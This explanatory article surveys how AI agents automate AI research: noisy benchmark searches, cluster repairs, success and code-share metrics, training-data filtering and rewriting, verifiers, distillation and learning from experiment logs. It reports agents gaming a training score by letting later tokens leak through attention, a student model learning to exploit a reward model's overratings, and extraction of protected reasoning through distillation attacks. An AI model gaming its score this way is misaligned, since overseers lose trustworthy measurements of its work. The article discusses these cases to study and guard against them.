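A reader in the discussion that simonpure started noticed that the last "improvement" in Karpathy's published autoresearch chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. When the agent tried the same seed in a later session, it didn't help.

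Karpathy's records for nanochat show how much luck can affect a score. He ran one version seven times with identical settings and scored each run on CORE, a collection of 22 tests. The scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of the seven runs fell short of the 0.2565 needed to match GPT-2. Karpathy notes that validation loss is much less noisy, which makes it a better score to use in a search.

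*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, 2026) examines whether luck could explain the gains from a series of changes Thomas had made to a small language model, one of which improved the result by only 0.3%. Thomas trained seven more models and found that the random starting values mattered quite a lot. Thomas was surprised that the other randomness in training made little difference when the starting values stayed the same. Repeating an experiment from the same starting values is therefore a poor test of whether a gain was due to luck.

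Rerunning the best changes with new seeds works because averaging $k$ runs reduces the noise from $s$ to $s/\sqrt{k}$. If the agent takes the ten best of its 700 useless changes and runs each five more times, the best new average will overstate its change by only about $0.7s$, instead of $3.1s$. That takes 50 extra runs, or 7% more than the original search. The baseline also needs repeated runs, because a single unlucky one will make every change look better than it is.

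The agent has consulted the held-out text 700 times, so the winning changes may fit the quirks of that text. New seeds don't fix this, so the final comparison still needs fresh data.

Karpathy's main result holds up well by these standards. He ran the improved 24-layer model five times and got an average CORE score of 0.2690, compared with 0.2571 for the seven earlier runs. The difference is more than twice the standard deviation of a single run, and each figure averages several runs. The gain also appeared in a model twice as deep as the one the agent had worked on, and on CORE, although the agent had been trying to lower validation loss. These runs tested all 20 changes together, so they can't show that each one helps.

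The 69.4% that Si and colleagues reported is less reliable. It is the highest of about 500 results on the same data that guided the search, and they didn't test whether the winning ideas carry over to larger models or other datasets. Its lead of 0.6 percentage points over the best student could easily be luck, but its 21-point gain over the baseline is much less likely to be.

### When the agent games the score

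An agent can also raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, without improving the model. This happened several times while Si and colleagues were developing their training-speed problem.

A language model should predict each token from the earlier ones alone. The program usually processes a whole passage at once to save time, so it has to hide the later tokens from the model. The agents in this project could change the attention mechanism, and some of their changes let information from later tokens leak through. The model could then use the tokens it was supposed to predict, so its loss fell even though it had become no better at predicting text.

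Si and colleagues fixed the scoring settings and wrote a new scoring function that makes the model predict one token at a time. Later tokens can't leak because the model doesn't have them yet. For the maths problem, they put the scoring code in a separate file that their system couldn't open or change.

Keeping the scoring code out of reach wouldn't have stopped the leak, because the agents changed the model without touching that code. The scoring program also has to control what information the model can access during the test, along with anything else that can raise the score without improving the model. That includes the random seed, which a program outside the agent's control should choose.

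## Coding and keeping experiments running

An overnight search like Karpathy's needs a working training script and a machine that keeps running. Engineers at a large laboratory spend much of their time maintaining many such scripts and machines, and companies now hand a good deal of this work to agents.

Some of the help is modest. In examples that CSET quotes, new data scientists at Anthropic have Claude Code read all of their code and explain how the parts fit together. The company's security engineers give it error reports, and say problems that used to take 10 to 15 minutes of reading now take about a third as long.

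### One bad setting

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a much larger repair. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster, the pool of machines that ran the jobs.

A training job starts with a list of environment settings, which control things like where it finds its data and how much detail it writes to its logs. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, and traced a crash to an obscure debugging flag, a switch meant to help engineers look for faults. Claude then used the flag to reproduce the crash reliably and confirmed a fix.

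Testing one setting at a time is slow, but it makes the cause clear. If Claude had changed five settings together and the crashes had stopped, it would still have had to work out which one mattered. Reproducing the crash helps rule out coincidence. Jobs on a big cluster also fail for unrelated reasons, so one job that doesn't crash doesn't prove much.

Claude took about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days, which is 8 to 12 times as long if a day means eight working hours. Nobody did the same repair by hand for comparison, and Anthropic presumably picked an example that went well. Still, the estimate is plausible for this kind of fault, because each test is simple and has an obvious result, and a person would spend much of the time starting jobs, waiting for them and reading logs. However, Claude needed access to a live cluster, where a mistake could have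 made things worse.

Claude also makes repairs that nobody would otherwise have made. In April 2026 it shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' programs use Claude. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so it didn't necessarily save four years of labour.

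Finding a fault and fixing it can be very different problems. OpenAI uses Codex to look for the causes of slowdowns in ChatGPT, and Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) gives the results for just over three months. The agents found the cause in over 600 of the more than 1,700 investigations tracked, and about 400 of those led to a proposed fix. Among the fixes engineers eventually shipped, about 50 matched or drew on an agent's suggestion, and only about 15 were the agent's code exactly as written.

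Agents found a cause in roughly a third of the cases, but engineers shipped fewer than 4% of the proposed fixes unchanged. We can't tell from these counts how many of the other proposals were bad. Engineers may have decided that some slowdowns were too small to fix, or preferred to fix others in a different way. Even then, the agent may have saved them from searching for the cause.

### What agents finish without help

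Results are just as uneven in OpenAI's research. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Monitoring a run means checking that the loss is still falling and that no machine has dropped out. If something breaks, someone has to restart the run from the last saved copy of the model. This work goes on day and night, but the problems are often familiar. Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users, and it has to give correct results and use expensive processors efficiently. The engineers Owen interviewed in 2024 made a similar distinction between bugs that are easy to check and large systems that are hard to make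 efficient.

Longer tasks are also harder. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) reports the share that OpenAI's agents completed with nobody stepping in:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages leave out tasks that agents finished with help. OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a quick correction or a long rescue, so we can't infer from this how much of the researcher's time the agent saved.

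The hours are estimates, and for the September figures an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, which probably favours work with a clear result, such as a bug fix, over work like interpreting a surprising experiment.

The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. If an agent succeeds at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of difficult coding tasks, it will succeed half the time when researchers give it equal numbers of each. If they learn to give it three monitoring tasks for every coding task, its success rate will rise to 65%, even though the agent hasn't improved. Researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder work, which hides some of its improvement. OpenAI says its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so this effect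 may be substantial.

Anthropic reports a higher number for a different set of tasks. Claude succeeded in 76% of Claude Code sessions in the most difficult tier in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. This tier consists of loosely defined problems for which even the engineer may not know what a good solution would be, and it included the crashed training jobs.

A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. Another copy of Claude judges this, and it may overlook the same mistakes as the copy that did the work. Users don't correct bugs they don't notice, so some sessions with hidden bugs probably count as successes. These problems affect the measured success rate more than its trend, unless users have also become less careful, as they did with Claude Code's permission requests.

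### Counting code and agent hours

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a slight underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. It also leaves out a lot of research code, since a script for a single experiment may never reach production.

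Google has reported a similar figure. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. The figure covers all of Google, and Google DeepMind, which builds its frontier models, doesn't seem to have published a separate one. Some DeepMind employees also use Anthropic's Claude Code. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes some Google employees complaining that AI is bad at coding and makes their jobs harder.

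A company can have AI write most of its code and still depend on people for most of its work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures more broadly how much of AI research and development AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, which is close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it takes, so a large volume of easy code doesn't dominate the result. But Claude produces some of the ratings, and outsiders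 can check very little. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI measures how long its agents run in agent-workdays of eight hours each. Before June, the agents in its research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or about 25 hours, which is roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock.

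An hour of agent time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's time. Eight hours of agent time are counted the same whether the agent solves a problem or spends the whole night on a bad idea. Researchers may also run several agents on one problem and keep only the best answer. But a fast agent can do in one hour what takes a person a day, as with the crashed training jobs.

Spending has risen even faster than running time. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, while the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI calculates these amounts from customer prices, not its own costs. They also depend on which model people use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that the median rose sharply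 in late July and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If a new model costs more per word, spending can rise without more work being done.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

Researchers now use agents for a wider range of work. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases and found that code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the output.

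OpenAI measured this in tokens, which understates the importance of planning because an agent might write thousands of tokens of code to carry out a decision that takes one sentence to state. Even so, if agents had started choosing research directions much more often, their discussions of what to try would probably have been longer.

As agents have given researchers more technical help, researchers have asked each other for less. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels. OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel where researchers asked these questions instead, so agents are the likely explanation, though better tools or documentation could have contributed.

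This frees up time for the people who used to answer those questions, but it also removes a reason for colleagues to talk. An Anthropic employee described the small favours that colleagues once did each other, such as helping to get a script running, as a "gift economy" that made people aware of one another's work. Claude is faster and expects nothing in return, but the employee called each request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration".

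### When review replaces typing

An engineer who delegates coding still has to decide whether to accept the result. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Reviewing all of it as carefully as before would take about eight times as long, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

So Anthropic has automated part of the review too. Before anyone can merge a change, a Claude reviewer checks it for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

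That result is useful because good engineers had missed these bugs. But the reviewer would also have missed about two-thirds of them, and Anthropic doesn't report the number of false alarms, which waste engineers' time and can lead them to ignore warnings. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code, so the test is weak evidence of how well Claude catches mistakes in its own code.

A bug in research code can be harder to notice than one on a public website, because it may only produce a wrong number, while a website bug often causes an outage. In the training-speed experiments by Si and colleagues, a leak of later tokens made the scores look better, so nobody had a reason to suspect a bug until they looked closely at the model. Reviewers therefore have to check whether an experiment measures what it should, as well as whether the code runs.

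At a software conference covered in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Brian Yang of OpenAI described one way to cope with the volume. His team built ChatGPT's advertising product with Codex and no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, ran agents in sandboxes and reviewed their changes in batches. It still had trouble with "slop", meaning poor code produced in bulk, and unsafe actions by agents. Yang advised other teams to adopt the method gradually, and compared engineers to managers of agents.

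Anthropic's staff disagree about how good Claude's code is, though many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Good code here means code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Clarity matters more as people write less of the code themselves, because they have to understand it from reading alone.

They also disagree about the job. One employee hadn't written any code for about five months and called the change "a crazy adventure". Another said that on good days, when everything works, it can feel as if "nothing I do matters", and that on bad days, when things break for no obvious reason, they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One of Owen's interviewees warned of this danger in 2024, saying that researchers learn what decisions an experiment involves by writing its code. *Anthropic Publishes Internal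 Research* (2025) summarises an earlier survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, which found similar worries about fading skills and job satisfaction. They were using Claude in about 60% of their work at the time.

In the interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI's researchers also complained about slop and about their agents' research judgment. They said that the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

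## How models improve training data

Research agents can also work on the text that a model learns from. This is promising because one better dataset cut nanochat's training time by more than all 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found.

Good training data is correct and varied, contains few duplicates, and teaches the model something it can't already do. A model trained on data with errors learns those errors, and it will be weak on subjects the data leaves out. Duplicates waste training time and encourage memorising. These aims can conflict. If a company keeps only the documents that score best on some measure of quality, it may end up with documents that are all alike.

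### Choosing which documents to keep

Pretraining data comes mostly from web pages, and most of them are poor. Filtering often removes up to 99% of the initial collection, according to *Recycling the Web* (2025). A filter scores each document on things like its length, how much it repeats itself, and how well a small language model predicts it. Text is often boilerplate if it is very easy to predict and garbage if it is very hard to predict.

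People usually design these filters by hand. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to write them, in much the same kind of loop that Karpathy's agent uses on training code. The agent had to pick 2.6% of the 553 million documents in ClimbMix, the dataset that had helped nanochat. To test each filter, the program trained a small model four times on a sample of the chosen documents, with a different random seed each time, and returned the results. Each test took about ten minutes, and each search tried 200 filters.

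One of the two winning filters picks a third of its documents at random, which preserves variety. It picks the rest by comparing three documents at a time on variety of wording, predictability, length and text density. Predictability counts for much less when the wording is repetitive, so the filter doesn't favor boilerplate. A little random noise occasionally lets weaker documents through.

The gains were tiny. On the small model, the error was 0.9484 bits per byte with randomly picked documents and 0.9475 with this filter. The better of the two filters kept a small, statistically significant lead over random selection up to about 900 million parameters, but random selection was slightly ahead at 1.4 billion. The filters also did better on most of the comparisons on CORE, the collection of 22 tests, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

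The filters that people had designed did worse than random selection on bits per byte, and one of them raised the small model's error to 0.9954. This counts somewhat less against the filters because the held-out text also came from ClimbMix. A random sample of ClimbMix resembles that text automatically, while a filter that changes the mix of documents is at a disadvantage. ClimbMix's makers had also already filtered it carefully, which left less to gain from further filtering.

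Developers also have to decide how much of each kind of text to include. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training many small models, each on a different mixture of more than 50 groups of datasets. Synthetic and curated code improved coding scores, while conversation and factual text improved common-sense reasoning, so the best mixture depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

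### Cleaning and rewriting poor text

Some documents that a filter rejects contain useful information in a bad form. A forum post might explain clearly how to mend a tap but be full of adverts and spelling mistakes. A language model can rewrite the post and keep the explanation.

*RePro* (2025) describes the usual process, in which researchers filter the original text and keep the good part, have a model rephrase documents, filter the new versions by the same standard, and mix those that pass with the good originals. *RePro* also uses reinforcement learning to train the rephrasing model to preserve the original meaning, since a fluent rewrite can easily introduce a false statement.

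*Recycling the Web* reports that adding rewritten text to filtered web text raised a model's average score on 22 tasks by 1.0 percentage point at 1 billion parameters, 1.3 points at 3 billion and 2.5 points at 7 billion. The mixture also scored higher than web text filtered from a pool twice as large. About 82% of the added text came from documents that a filter would have discarded. The gain grew with model size, the opposite of what Meng and colleagues found with their filters, though this comparison covers only three sizes.

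Different subjects need different repairs. Web pages about maths often have broken equations, for example, and writing a separate set of cleaning instructions for hundreds of categories would take experts a very long time. Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Darwinism Part II*, gave the job to a group of models:

1. One model reads 100 documents from a category and lists what is wrong with them.
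2. Another writes cleaning instructions.
3. A third follows the instructions on 500 documents.
4. A fourth compares 50 of the results with the originals, rates them from 1 to 10 and explains what still needs fixing.
5. The second model revises the best instructions so far, and the process repeats.

After 30 rounds in each of eight categories, the best cleaning instructions reduced 672 billion tokens of academic web text to 504 billion. Mi and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters on the raw and cleaned text. The average score on 18 tests was 40.2 with the raw text and 44.1 with the cleaned text. Almost half of that gain came from two tests, one of general knowledge and one of medicine. The cleaned text also did better than DCLM, a well-known filtered dataset, which gave an average of 42.4. DCLM covers the web in general, so the difference may partly reflect the subject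 matter.

The ratings in step 4 are a shortcut. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the real test of a dataset is to train a model on it, which is slow and expensive. Mi and colleagues say this takes thousands of GPU-hours for each set of instructions. Their shortcut seems to have worked: when they trained models on the resulting data, the top-rated instructions beat weaker ones by 2.9 points. The top-rated instructions mostly removed noise and tidied the format, and left the content alone.

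### Solving problems many times

A model can also produce new training data by solving problems. It attempts each problem many times, a verifier checks the answers, and the company trains a model on the solutions that pass. In programming, the verifier can run tests. In maths, it can compare the final answer with a known one or check a formal proof.

This works even when the model usually fails. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts is

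$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$$

A model that nearly always fails in one attempt can still solve almost every problem of this difficulty if it makes many attempts. The next model can learn from the correct solutions to succeed more often.

Microsoft's rStar-Math, published in January 2025, applied the idea to 747,000 maths problems. In each of four rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote solutions and the researchers trained it on the good ones. Its accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. To reach 90.0%, the model also searched through many possible solutions at test time, so better training data explains only part of the gain.

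The weak point is the verifier. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts by mistake. If it accepts every correct answer, then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $f = 2\%$, this is $0.019 / 0.069$, or about 28%. The verifier catches 98% of wrong answers, but there are 19 wrong answers for every correct one, so the 2% it misses make up over a quarter of the data. More attempts don't lower this share, because they produce correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

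The share of accepted answers that are wrong is much higher on harder problems. If the model succeeds only 0.5% of the time, about 80% of accepted answers are wrong. If a problem has no solution, perhaps because of a misprint, every accepted answer is wrong, and 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one accepted answer. To get the share of wrong answers down to 5% in the original example, the verifier could accept only about one in every 360 wrong answers.

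A second verifier would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If each accepted 2% of wrong answers, both would accept only 0.04%, and the share of bad data would fall from 28% to under 1%. But two language models often accept the same wrong answers, so the real improvement would be smaller. Verifier errors also affect reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

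A correct solution may still be poor training data if, for example, the model tried three approaches that failed before it found one that worked. A company can cut the failed attempts, check that the remaining steps still lead to the answer, and train the next model on the shorter version so that it learns to start with the right approach.

Some evidence suggests that shorter reasoning helps. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project unrelated to the one by Meng and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to train a small model on science problems. The model's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.9%, and the share of its answers that ran out of space before finishing fell from 24% to 4%. The researchers attribute about half of the accuracy gain to more concise reasoning. This supports cutting dead ends out of training data only indirectly, because nobody had cut them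 from this model's data.

Cutting too much from training data can also make it less useful. OpenAI trained student models for programming and defensive security work on either a stronger model's exact reasoning or a high-level summary of it. O'Shei (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the students trained on the exact reasoning did better. One possible reason is that a summary leaves out how the stronger model noticed and recovered from its mistakes.

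### Writing tasks and graders

For reinforcement learning, a company needs tasks and a way to grade attempts, and the tasks have to be at the right level. A common method has the model attempt a task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If all the attempts get the same grade, there is nothing to learn from. With eight attempts graded pass or fail, the chance of this is

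$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

where $p$ is again the success rate. That is about 66% when the model succeeds 5% of the time, but under 1% when it succeeds half the time.

Kulikov and colleagues built an agent that adjusts the difficulty of its tasks. One model reads a computer science paper and writes a question about it, along with a rubric listing the points a good answer should earn. A weak model and a strong one each try the question three times, and a judge grades their answers with the rubric. The agent accepts the question if the strong model averages at least 65%, the weak one stays under 50%, and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. Otherwise, it sends the first model feedback on what went wrong, and that model writes another question.

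An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. Of the rejected questions, 80% were too easy, often because they called for a general summary, which the weak model could write plausibly without understanding the details. Later questions were about particular steps of an algorithm or the reasons for a design choice.

They then trained one copy of the weak model, which has 4 billion parameters, on 1,300 of these questions, and another copy on 1,300 ordinary questions that the same question writer had produced in one go. On a test of the harder questions, the original model scored 0.366, the copy trained on ordinary questions scored 0.500, and the copy trained on the agent's questions scored 0.632. On a test of ordinary questions, they scored 0.630, 0.727 and 0.774 respectively.

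In law, by contrast, the ordinary questions were so hard that the weak model often scored zero on at least four of five attempts. The agent made the questions easier, and training on them again helped. On an outside test of legal reasoning, the score rose from 0.280 to 0.377 after training on the ordinary questions and to 0.441 after training on the agent's. GPT-5 graded the test, which matters because a different model, Kimi K2.6, had written the training questions and graded the answers during training.

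These comparisons give each method the same number of questions, but the agent used far more computing on each one. A fairer test would let the ordinary method use that much computing to produce extra questions. The science experiment partly addresses this. Combining both sets of problems doubled the amount of data but raised accuracy by 2.7 points, less than the 3.2 points from the agent's problems alone. On an outside science test, however, the agent's problems added only 1.0 point, compared with 0.7 for ordinary ones.

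Agents can also improve the data-writing agent. Kulikov and colleagues had another agent revise the data-writing agent's instructions over 233 attempts, and the share of questions that met the standard rose from 62% to 80%. One helpful change was to stop deducting marks for errors, because the deductions were often made wrongly and lowered the strong model's scores.

### Agents that design the whole recipe

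A complete data recipe combines all of these steps. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), an agent first finds datasets, works out how to filter, rewrite or correct them, and proposes combinations that fit a fixed budget. A separate search then looks for the best combination.

PostTrainBench tests how well agents do the whole job of post-training a model. It gives an agent a model that has only been pretrained, one GPU and ten hours, and asks it to raise the model's score on a particular test. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that even strong agents made basic mistakes, such as formatting conversations in a way the model didn't expect. They gave the agent tools and rules based on how people do this work. When preparing data, the agent had to choose sources based on earlier failures, build the dataset, and check it for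 duplicates, garbage and leaked test questions before training.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model after pretraining only | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 agent without the tools | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 agent with the tools | 26.9 |
| Developers' own finished models | 51.1 |

The tools helped a weaker agent more, raising its average from 12.1 to 19.6. On one of the four models, the training tools were more useful than the data tools. Removing the training tools lowered the score from 32.6 to 20.2, while removing the data tools lowered it to 29.1.

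The developers' models scored about twice as high as the best agent's. The developers had far more than the agent's ten hours and one GPU, so the gap reflects resources as much as skill. But the agent had an easier job in that it could prepare for a single test, while the developers needed a model that was good at many things. After each training run, the tools also showed the agent 15 test questions with their correct answers, which makes it easy to tune the data to the test.

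### Gwern's argument for keeping a model internal

In January 2025, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that a strong reasoning model might be worth more as a source of training data than as a product. OpenAI had recently released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and announced its successor, o3. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Gwern wrote that much of the point of a model like o1 was "to generate training data for the next model". OpenAI could train o3 on o1's solution to every problem it solved, with the dead ends removed.

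A model can often find a better answer if it has more time, but extra time has diminishing returns. A company can train a second model to reach those better answers quickly, then give that model time to work on harder problems. By this argument, each round produces data that the previous model couldn't have produced at a reasonable cost.

A company that uses its best model to produce training data has two reasons to keep that model internal. Processors that are answering customers' questions can't produce training data at the same time, and competitors could train their own models on the answers. The company could instead sell a smaller, cheaper model trained on the best one's output. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI released o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, at all.

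Gwern thought Anthropic had already done this by holding back a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and using it to train a new version of the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it later that month, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model had any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial of the Opus story. But Amodei also said that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, which fits the original version better than the updated one Gwern meant. The example is therefore unproven, though it's hard to see why Amodei would deny the rumour for only one version.

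Gwern was right about the value of the data. By February 2026, AI companies routinely trained smaller models on the output of their larger ones (distillation), and competitors were trying hard to get that output too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Besides collecting answers, DeepSeek had Claude grade work against rubrics and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in making the copying sound important, but the companies' effort suggests that they also considered it important.

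The case for not selling the model has held up less well. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing strong models, often after a period of internal use. One reason is that customers provide some of the money for training. Amodei wrote that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources". A company that kept its best model to itself would free up processors now but could afford fewer later.

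Companies also compromise by selling the answers and hiding the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats this as a safety issue, because a copied model could give dangerous hacking skills to people who would misuse them. OpenAI's testers extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54% of attempts, but from GPT-6.2 Astra in only 0.2%. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

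### Learning from its own output

Mistakes could build up if each model learns from the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training a series of language models, each on text written by the one before it. The models got steadily worse and lost rare material first.

Rare material disappears by chance. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on.

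Keeping the original data largely prevents this. Suppose a series of models tries to estimate an average. The first uses $n$ real measurements, and each later one uses $n$ made-up measurements scattered around its predecessor's estimate. If every model throws away the old measurements, each adds a fresh error of the same size, and after $k$ models the expected squared error is $k$ times what it was at first. If every model keeps all the earlier measurements, the new ones are only $1/k$ of the total by the $k$th model, so the expected squared error is

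$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{k^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the original. After ten models, that is 1.55 times instead of 10. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for a simple statistical model in 2024, and found that real language models also stopped getting worse when the original data stayed in the mix.

In this example the made-up measurements do no lasting damage, but they don't help either, because they add no information to the real ones. To improve, a model needs information it didn't already have. That information can come from a verifier that rejects wrong answers, a document that the model rewrites, or a stronger model.

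Many of the best results come from a strong model teaching a weaker one. In Kulikov and colleagues' experiments, the student had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, wrote its questions and graded its answers. After training, the student beat a model with 397 billion parameters on the legal test, but the larger model hadn't had the same training. These results don't show that Kimi K2.6 could improve itself in the same way. Kulikov and colleagues suggest, however, that the same model could serve as both the strong and the weak model if the strong version got more time or extra information.

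The line between a model teaching itself and learning from a larger model isn't always clear. rStar-Math's 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own training data in later rounds, but a much larger model wrote the solutions for the first round. Yang's Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), comes closer to self-teaching. Yang started with a fixed amount of human text and had a model generate more pretraining data from it, without help from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The model's basic abilities improved.

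A company that is behind can catch up by training its model on a stronger model's outputs. The company with the strongest model can't do this, so it has to rely on verifiers, experiments and new human data. Only progress from these sources could compound in the way that recursive self-improvement requires.

### Experiment logs as training data

AI research produces data with a built-in verifier, because a training run shows whether a proposed change worked. Wang and colleagues found that reading old experiment records helps a model predict new results. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried training a model on such records so that it would propose better experiments.

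The obvious methods failed. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and 300 records of changes to small language models. The table shows the average effect of Qwen3.8-27B's proposals on ordinary language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte. Positive numbers are improvements.

| How the model used the records | Average gain |
|---|---|
| No records | −7.9 |
| Read all 300 before proposing | +4.0 |
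| Trained on all 300 | −12.2 |
| Trained only on the successful ones | −23.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with predicted results | +17.1 |

Training only on the successes gave the worst result, although the same method worked for maths, where the verifier was nearly perfect. Three hundred examples are probably too few, and a change that helps one model may harm another, so copying past successes isn't enough.

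Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than 300 results. Lin and colleagues considered a typical training programme with 25,600 proposals. Running them all, at about 45 GPU-hours each, would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. Instead, they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol read a set of real records and predict how much each proposal would help, and they used its predictions as the reward. At three points during training, they ran some of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the true results to its records. The whole process took 200 real experiments.

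In a version without those corrections, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time at first but only 37% by the end, which is worse than chance, because the student had learned to make the kind of proposal that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol wrongly predicted that a change to nanochat's optimiser would help, and the share of the student's nanochat proposals that used it grew from 30% to 79%. With the corrections, that share fell to 8%.

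The trained model also did better on average than GPT-6 Sol, which gained only 6.2 even after reading all 300 records. But the trained model won just 52% of their head-to-head comparisons on ordinary language models, so its higher average came from a few big improvements. In a test on Qwen3, a model family that Lin and colleagues had left out of training, it won 62.5% of the comparisons and its average gain was more than twice as large.

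## How agents do on whole research tasks

When an agent is given a whole research project, its success depends heavily on how much it has to decide for itself. In the most specified tests, a person has already chosen the problem, the starting code and the scoring method. In the most open ones, the agent gets a question and has to work out what would count as an answer.

### Improving code that someone else supplies

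In 2024, METR compared agents with human experts on the seven research-engineering problems in RE-Bench, an early test of agents on specified tasks. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents found quick improvements but gained much less from extra time than the experts did.

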